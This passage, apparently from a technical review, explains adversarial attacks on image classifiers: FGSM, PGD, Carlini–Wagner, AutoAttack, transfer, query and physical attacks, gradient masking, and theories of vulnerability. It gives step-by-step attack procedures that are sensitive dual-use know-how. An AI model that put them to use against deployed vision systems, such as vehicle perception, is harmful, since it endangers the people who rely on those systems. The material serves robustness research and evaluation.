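For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so the best attack can be calculated by hand. Suppose a classifier with three features computes the score s = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.6, and outputs yes if s is positive. For the input x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.8), the score is s = 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the output is yes. To change it, the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.3.

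The gradient of s is w, so lowering the first feature by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and lowering the third by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. The smallest perturbation that lowers the score by 0.3 depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm in the last row is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

| Norm | Smallest δ that reaches the boundary | Size |
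| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.086, 0.086, −0.086) | 0.3/3.5 ≈ 0.086 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029) | 0.3/2.29 ≈ 0.131 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.15, 0, 0) | 0.3/2 = 0.15 |

For the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, and the solution changes every feature by the same amount. For ℓ2, the divisor is the length of w, and each feature changes in proportion to its weight. For ℓ1, the divisor is the largest absolute weight, and only the first feature changes. Each δ brings the score to exactly 0, so any slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the answer.

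With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This lowers the score by 0.35 to −0.05, and the answer becomes no. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would lower the score by only 0.229, which is not enough to change the answer. Of the eight ways to move each feature up or down by 0.1, only the FGSM perturbation changes the answer.

### Many small steps

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can fail to cause an error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that the error rate FGSM caused on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Their targeted attack, which took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each, succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

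The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both training and testing. Although the name says descent, the attack climbs the loss. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each value of x.
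2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move each value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by resetting any value that is more than ε away from its original to the nearest allowed value.
4. Clip any value below 0 or above 1, so that the result is a valid image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 7 to 100 times.

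Suppose a pixel value is 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and α is 2, one upward step takes it to 107 and a second takes it to 109, which the projection resets to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves down again. An attacker can restart the procedure from other random points and keep the best result.

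Since the loss has many local maxima, PGD's result might depend heavily on its starting point. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The resulting perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, but their losses were almost the same. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find maxima with much higher loss, although they acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

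Adding steps and restarts still lowered accuracy. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, a robust network was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack address the second problem, finding the smallest δ. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the calculation in the hand-worked example. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, computes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, takes the step, and repeats until the real network changes its label. The procedure tends to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

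With more than two classes, there is a boundary for each alternative class k. DeepFool estimates its distance as

(score of the predicted class − score of k) / ‖gradient of that difference‖₂

and steps towards the nearest. Recall the photograph with scores of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for ship. If the difference between the cat and dog scores has a gradient of length 1, the dog boundary is about 1.5 away. If the difference between the cat and ship scores has a gradient of length 7, the ship boundary is only 3.5/7 = 0.5 away. The nearest wrong label is then ship, although dog has the higher score. A small margin alone therefore doesn't mean that a decision is easy to change, since the gradient matters as much.

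On one CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations was on average 2.3% of the image's, compared with 2.4% for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and the older method took more than 50. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which limits the ℓ∞ norm, because the researchers measured ℓ2 and used a single ε for all images. DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

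Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, which adds a penalty to the size of δ, and looked for a better penalty. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

where the Z are the scores for x + δ before the softmax. With κ = 0, the second term is the amount by which the best other class still leads t. Once t takes the lead, this term is zero and only the size of δ counts. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue until t leads by κ, which yields a more confident error.

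The constant c again balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works. In their comparison of penalties, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write the changed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, which can take any value.

They compared seven penalties on MNIST. With a randomly chosen target class, the penalty on scores succeeded every time, but the same difference computed from softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. A confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original image, so their gradients are too small to guide the optimiser well.

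Carlini and Wagner built versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ as well. Some of their perturbations are so small that rounding to whole pixel values can undo them, in which case a further search over rounded images repairs the damage. On ImageNet, they could make the network Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. (Another group of attacks chooses which pixels to change by means of a saliency map.)

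### Which label the attacker uses

The loss in FGSM and PGD depends on a label. An attack using the true label makes the correct class less likely, while one using the predicted label makes the network's current answer less likely. The two attacks are the same if the network classifies x correctly. If it doesn't, attacking the predicted label may correct the mistake.

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen class t by reversing the sign of the step, which gives δ = −ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). Kurakin and colleagues often chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

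This choice matters for adversarial training. An Inception v3 network trained on FGSM images made with the true labels correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs but 88.7% of those perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, so the attack had made the photographs easier to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM changes an image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation. They found no label leaking when they used the least likely class in training and testing. The network then scored 77.3% on clean photographs and 73.4% on perturbed ones. Iterative attacks didn't leak labels either, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against testing with one-step attacks that use the true label.

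Leaked information may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks trained on images made without true labels. It suggests that one-step training curves the loss surface, so that a short step along the gradient at the clean image, which is meant to raise the loss, can lower it. If so, the effect would not require the network to recognise leaked information. A random start before the single step helps against label leaking in training, according to *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018).

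Training on one-step perturbations can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks, even when the perturbations are computed without the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on images perturbed in one step toward the class to which it assigned the lowest probability. The network classified 74.5% of such images correctly at a perturbation size of 8/255, but only 3.0% when they made the same kind of attack in many small steps.

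### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack may fail only because the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

One reason for failure is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs. For example, a defence could multiply all the model's scores by 100, so that those of the cat photograph become 400, 250 and 50. Every image keeps its label, so the adversarial examples are the same as before. But the probability of dog is now about e⁻¹⁵⁰, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision. If the true label is cat, the loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, and PGD doesn't move.

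Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains one network with the scores divided by a constant before the softmax, then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that this only makes the scores very large. After they shrank the scores and made two other small changes, an existing attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their own attack, which avoids the softmax, succeeded on all of them.

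Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the problem in many defences and showed how to get around it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the three kinds of gradient they dealt with:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The attacker keeps the real operation when computing the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
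- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the whole chain.

With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined, all accepted at the same major conference that year.

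Such an attack is adaptive, meaning that it is designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how that defence works. Researchers proposing defences soon began to test them with adaptive attacks themselves. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen recent defences whose creators had done so. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

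### AutoAttack

Even so, an automatic test can catch many of the errors. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning because all its settings are fixed in advance.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores before the softmax. For a correctly classified image, its basic form is

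DLR = −(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

For the cat photograph, this loss is −1.5/3.5, or about −0.43. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it, so that scaling can't make its gradient vanish as it did with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses the resulting scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

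Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The table shows accuracies in percent, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, for four CIFAR-10 models, one each from Carmon and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues.

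| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

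For the Carmon model, all three gradient-based attacks give similar results, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected, because it has less information. The other rows show gradient masking. The Pang model appears almost 90% robust under the cross-entropy attack, but the DLR attack finds an adversarial example for every image. On the Xiao model, FAB finds no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which uses random search, does better than any of the gradient-based attacks. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell much less, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

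*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* notes that AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that requires adaptive attacks, a variety of attacks, and a check that each has converged.

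### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Robustness figures can still be too high. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several examples. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. The same year, Kassis and colleagues broke defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outputs. Guo and colleagues found that one term of the attacker's loss can dominate the gradient and misdirect the search. Their attack, which corrects for this, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

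Talluri contributes a program that checks for gradient masking before it runs attacks that take a lot of computation. One check uses the linear approximation to estimate how much the loss could still rise within the budget. A high value after an attack means that the search has not finished. However, the estimate is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so this check alone would not detect the multiplied cat scores. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the program flagged did mask gradients, but this figure doesn't account for the cases it missed.

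Language models may eventually automate adaptive attacks too. In a 2025 test that Talluri describes, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the code of defences and asked them to break the defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but 13% of researchers' actual implementations. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the implementations. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

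Another open question is how much results depend on how the norm lets an attacker distribute the change. In the hand-worked example, the best ℓ1 attack put the entire change on one feature. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether attacks on real networks need this concentration by keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and capping how much any single value could change.

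Capping how much an attack can change any one input value usually does little to reduce its success against ordinary networks. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values. One attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255.

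The attack must respect the cap during the search. Clipping finished perturbations reduced one attack's success rate to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when it searched under the cap from the start. In the three-feature example, clipping the change of 0.15 to 0.1 leaves the score at 0.1, so the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the cap in advance can also raise the second feature by 0.1, which brings the score to the boundary with a total ℓ1 change of 0.2.

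Results varied more for adversarially trained networks. For two networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This is plausible because such training protects against small changes to many values. However, a different ℓ1 attack on one of these networks remained effective under a cap of 4/255.

On an ImageNet vision transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples within its budget. When Shirian and colleagues ran the attack five times instead of once on another ImageNet network, a similar gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2.

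## Can an attack work without access to the model, or outside the computer?

PGD and the other gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which the owner of a commercial system normally keeps secret. An attacker without them can compute a perturbation on a different model and rely on it to fool the target too, or send the target many altered images and use its outputs to decide how to change the image next. Both approaches often succeed against ordinary networks, but they assume that the attacker can submit exact pixel values. In an attack through a camera, the perturbation also has to work after printing and under changes in lighting and viewpoint.

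### Computing the perturbation on a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute, a model for the same task whose parameters are known, and submits the result to the target. The attacker needs no earlier contact with the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed such transfer in 2013, though the rates varied widely.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under a common set of conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the substitute. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each model misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a very different design.

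| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Iterated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

A perturbation computed in ten small steps fools ResNet-50 almost every time, but it fools every other model in the table less often than one computed in a single step. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the substitute that other models don't share. Momentum reduces the problem by combining the current gradient with those of earlier steps. Many newer attacks compute gradients on several altered copies of the image, such as resized or shifted ones. OPS, the best of these, combines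 such alterations with random perturbations.

An attacker can also use several substitutes at once. With four convolutional networks instead of one, the momentum attack's success against ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. (Some attacks instead concentrate on features that an attribution method ranks as important.)

The figures for the adversarially trained model include photographs that it would misclassify without any attack. Three attacks of very different strength all score about 40% against it, so most of that 40% is probably the model's ordinary error rate. The attacks also use a perturbation budget twice the usual 8/255.

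It is harder to make a target model give one particular wrong label than to make it give any wrong label. The most successful targeted attack that uses altered copies had an average success rate of 56.6% over thirteen models, including the substitute, but it succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained model.

### Robust models make better substitutes

The choice of substitute also affects how well an attack transfers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones. They adversarially trained 36 network designs, then tested transfer using four small designs as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet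 photographs, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made with a robust substitute model lower accuracy more than attacks made with an ordinary one, by six percentage points against ordinary targets and 35 against robust targets. A test that uses only ordinary substitutes can therefore make a robust model look much safer from transfer attacks than it is.

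Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models learn similar features. In their attribution maps for a picture of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the head and legs should affect any model that uses them to recognise ostriches. This is plausible, but the maps cover only a few examples.

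The experiment supports only limited conclusions because Awad and colleagues trained the robust models to resist changes of 2/255 but attacked them with changes of 16/255. Even at 5/255, a direct PGD attack cut the accuracy of one of these models from 63.5% to 8.1%. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be reasonable, since strong perturbations computed on robust networks can change what people see.

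### Working out a direction from the answers

In a query attack, the attacker can't compute the gradient directly but can estimate it from the model's outputs. Suppose an attacker can't see the weights (2, −1, 0.5) of the three-feature classifier in the hand-worked example. The attacker raises the first feature by 0.01, sees the score rise by 0.02, and concludes that the derivative is 2. Three such queries, plus one for the original input, recover the whole gradient. The same procedure would take 3,073 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, so in practice attackers try random changes or make better use of earlier query results.

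*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that keeps a mean and a spread for every value of the perturbation. RIBA draws a random perturbation from this distribution, submits the perturbed image, and records how close the target model came to an error. It trains a small network with six hidden units on these records to predict how well any perturbation would work. Because the attacker knows this small network's parameters, RIBA can use the network's gradients to shift the distribution. It makes 120 such shifts between consecutive queries.

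The recorded quantity is the log probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the correct class. This equals the difference between the two classes' scores before the softmax, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Using plain probabilities instead raised the average number of queries in a smaller test from 107 to 579. Carlini and Wagner had found the same problem with probabilities in their white-box attack.

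The table gives RIBA's results, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The medians and averages cover successful attacks only. Square Attack is the random search that AutoAttack also uses.

| Target | ℓ∞ budget | Success | Median queries | Average queries | Median for Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | 50 | 107 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 99.2% | 66 | 239 | 31 |
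| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 79 | 311 | 102 |
| Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18% | 414 | 1,117 | not tested |

The last target is a model by Bartoldson and colleagues. White-box PGD, with up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18% of the same 100 images. Without gradients, the attacker therefore needed more queries but succeeded almost as often, so the model's training protected it rather than the secrecy of its parameters.

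Some services return only a label. Most small changes then leave the answer the same, so the attacker has to search at the decision boundary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, look for the direction in which the boundary is closest:

1. Choose a direction and find the distance to the boundary along it by binary search, with one query per halving.
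2. Tilt the direction slightly and query the point at that same distance. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in the tilted direction. If the label is right, the boundary is further away.
3. Combine the results of many random tilts into an estimated gradient, change the direction accordingly, and repeat.

Xu and colleagues add momentum, and one version of their attack also uses gradients from substitute models as directions to try. They attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and counted an attack as successful if the root mean square change per value was below about 0.032, or 8/255. After 10,000 queries, the success rate was 30.7% without substitutes and 78.8% with two. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, are also sensitive to image perturbations.

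Rate limits slow attacks that need many queries. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face service accepts 20 requests a minute, and the paid version accepts 10 a second by default. On the free version, 50 queries take two and a half minutes and 10,000 take more than eight hours. On the paid version, 10,000 take about 17 minutes.

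The queries can also reveal the attack, because they are near-copies of one another. The defence in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) compares queries over time, and it detected attacks within an average of 20 queries for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet. Both averages are lower than RIBA's medians, although the test did not include RIBA. However, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that Blacklight, an earlier defence of this type, never detected.

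### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks compute a new δ for each image. A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the label of most images when added to them, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had developed DeepFool, introduced the idea in 2016. Their algorithm adds the current vector to each training image in turn. If the label stays the same, DeepFool finds the smallest extra perturbation that would move the image across the boundary. The algorithm adds this to the vector and projects the result back into the budget.

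With an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, the resulting vectors changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These "fooling rates" count every changed prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A vector computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels given by each of the others. The directions that lead to errors are therefore partly shared across images and networks.

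### From pixels to printed objects

An attacker who can't submit a file has to change the object in front of the camera. A perturbation computed for exact pixel values can easily stop working there, because printers reproduce colours inexactly, the object's size in the picture depends on its distance, and lighting, angle and blur alter the pixels.

The usual remedy is to optimise over random transformations. Instead of maximising the loss for one image, the attacker maximises its average,

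average over random t of L(t(x + δ), y)

where each t is a simulated change of conditions, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light and a colour error from the printer. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves δ along the average gradient. Parts of δ that help at only one angle largely cancel out. Transfer attacks average over altered copies for a similar reason, to keep the perturbation from depending on details that will change.

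Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 and used it to 3D-print a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints. A high average doesn't guarantee success under every condition, and transformations missing from the simulation can still make the attack fail.

Physical attackers often print a conspicuous patch, limiting its area instead of keeping to a small ℓ∞ budget. Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* that flat patches work less well when angle and distance vary, so they cover a vehicle's entire surface with a computed texture. Testing such attacks requires moving the camera. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a small vehicle with two cameras from 10 metres to 2 metres away from their patches,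 recording about 144 image pairs per run.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

Two cameras side by side can measure distance because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The software finds the same point in both images and computes

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / shift

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, a point that shifts by 30 pixels between their images is 10 metres away. If the point belongs to a pattern of stripes that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, and these would put the point at 15 and 7.5 metres.

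A team led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this ambiguity by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of the patterned vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

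Unlike a small perturbation vector, this repeating pattern is visible, and no one has to compute it from a network's gradients. A striped fence can cause the same error with no attacker present. Conventional matching algorithms, which have no trained decision boundary, also make the mistake. It happens because the two images fit several distances, so the researchers changed how the software handles repetition instead of simply training it on more patterned images.

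Some repeated patterns fail to mislead the model. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) placed a simply repeated patch 7 metres away, and the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. They had to optimise the gaps within the pattern to cause large errors. The resulting patches also fooled a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense.

### Are small perturbations a realistic threat?

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues objected that research on adversarial examples mostly studied abstract scenarios with no clear link to a security problem. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, summarise the five situations that Gilmer and colleagues distinguished (the examples here are only illustrations):

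- Indistinguishable perturbation: no one may notice any change to a given input.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the change may be visible, but the content must survive, as when someone uploads a pirated film.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may use any input that looks normal, such as a face with ordinary glasses.
- Content-constrained input: the input must carry a certain message, as spam must.
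- Unconstrained input: anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

A small norm budget fits the first situation best, but few attackers are in that situation. Fenaux and Kerschbaum noted that research had begun to cover the third and fourth, but judged that the objection still partly held. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues made the related argument, based on industry cases, that actual attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, which take fewer resources than optimisation.

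Computed perturbations have also fooled commercial products in tests. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes a test with 60 images in which perturbations computed on Inception-v3 fooled Baidu's image recognition service. Researchers ran both this test and the one on the RealSense camera, so neither is evidence that criminals have used such attacks. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) covers a case closer to everyday use, though the sticker is a visible change to an object rather than a faint change to every pixel.

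Defenders of norm budgets reply that security is only one reason to measure robustness. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues also lists testing the worst case and measuring progress towards human abilities. On this view, images within ε of a photograph test whether the model has learned the task. If a change leaves a cat looking exactly like a cat but makes the network label it a truck, the network was relying on something other than what makes the picture a cat, whether or not anyone would ever make that change.

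The reply holds for models that fail the test. Passing proves less, because the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues studied gave the same answer even when the digit itself had changed. The reply also doesn't justify using robust accuracy to measure security, since a model's score at 8/255 doesn't predict how often someone with a sticker, a projector or a crudely edited image would succeed.

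## Why are trained networks so sensitive to small changes?

An ordinary network can mislabel a photograph when each colour value changes by one step, yet hardly react to random noise many times larger. An explanation has to account for both facts, and should also cover why a perturbation computed on one network often fools another. Researchers have looked for the cause in the summing of many inputs, in the data, in how networks store what they learn, and in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

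### Many small changes that add up

As in the hand-worked example, an FGSM perturbation pushes a linear classifier's score the same way at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a change of ε per input, the score moves by εmn.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.001 and each value changes by one step of 1/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.001 × 150,528 / 255, or about 0.59. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical change in the score grows only with the square root of the number of values. For weights of equal size, the typical change is 0.001 × 388 / 255, or about 0.0015, so the aligned perturbation has 388 times the effect with the same step size. If these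 weights determined the margin of 1.5 for the cat photograph in the earlier example, three aligned steps per value would erase it.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on digits with random noise added still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The effect doesn't require a deep network. A logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of images under FGSM with ε = 0.25. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they share the weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

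However, a large number of inputs isn't enough to cause this sensitivity. If an image's width and height are doubled by replacing each pixel with four copies, a linear classifier can give the same scores by dividing each weight by four. Then n is four times larger and m is four times smaller, so εmn is unchanged. The argument explains how a tiny change can have a large effect if the weights are large compared with the margin, but not why training produces such weights.

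In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument to apply. Many networks use only operations that are linear in pieces, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For such a network, a straight line between two images divides into segments on which its output changes exactly linearly, and Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds where each segment ends. They found many segments between an image and its FGSM version, whereas there would be only one if both lay in the same linear region. In one set of tests on ordinary networks, the FGSM direction also crossed more segments than a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36.

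Neighbouring segments can have nearly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%, and they concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

These measurements rule out a single linear function between an image and its adversarial version, but the effects of many small changes could still add up. If the gradient tripled in length along the way without changing direction, the error would be 200%, yet every small change would still push the same way, and the attack would work better than the linear approximation predicts. The finding that networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer segments than ordinary ones is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. If the more robust networks are also more linear, too much linearity can hardly be the whole cause.

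### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are sensitive to certain small patterns because those patterns help to classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish

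- useful: the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0
- robustly useful: the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is at least some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can perturb an image so that the feature predicts the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such features.

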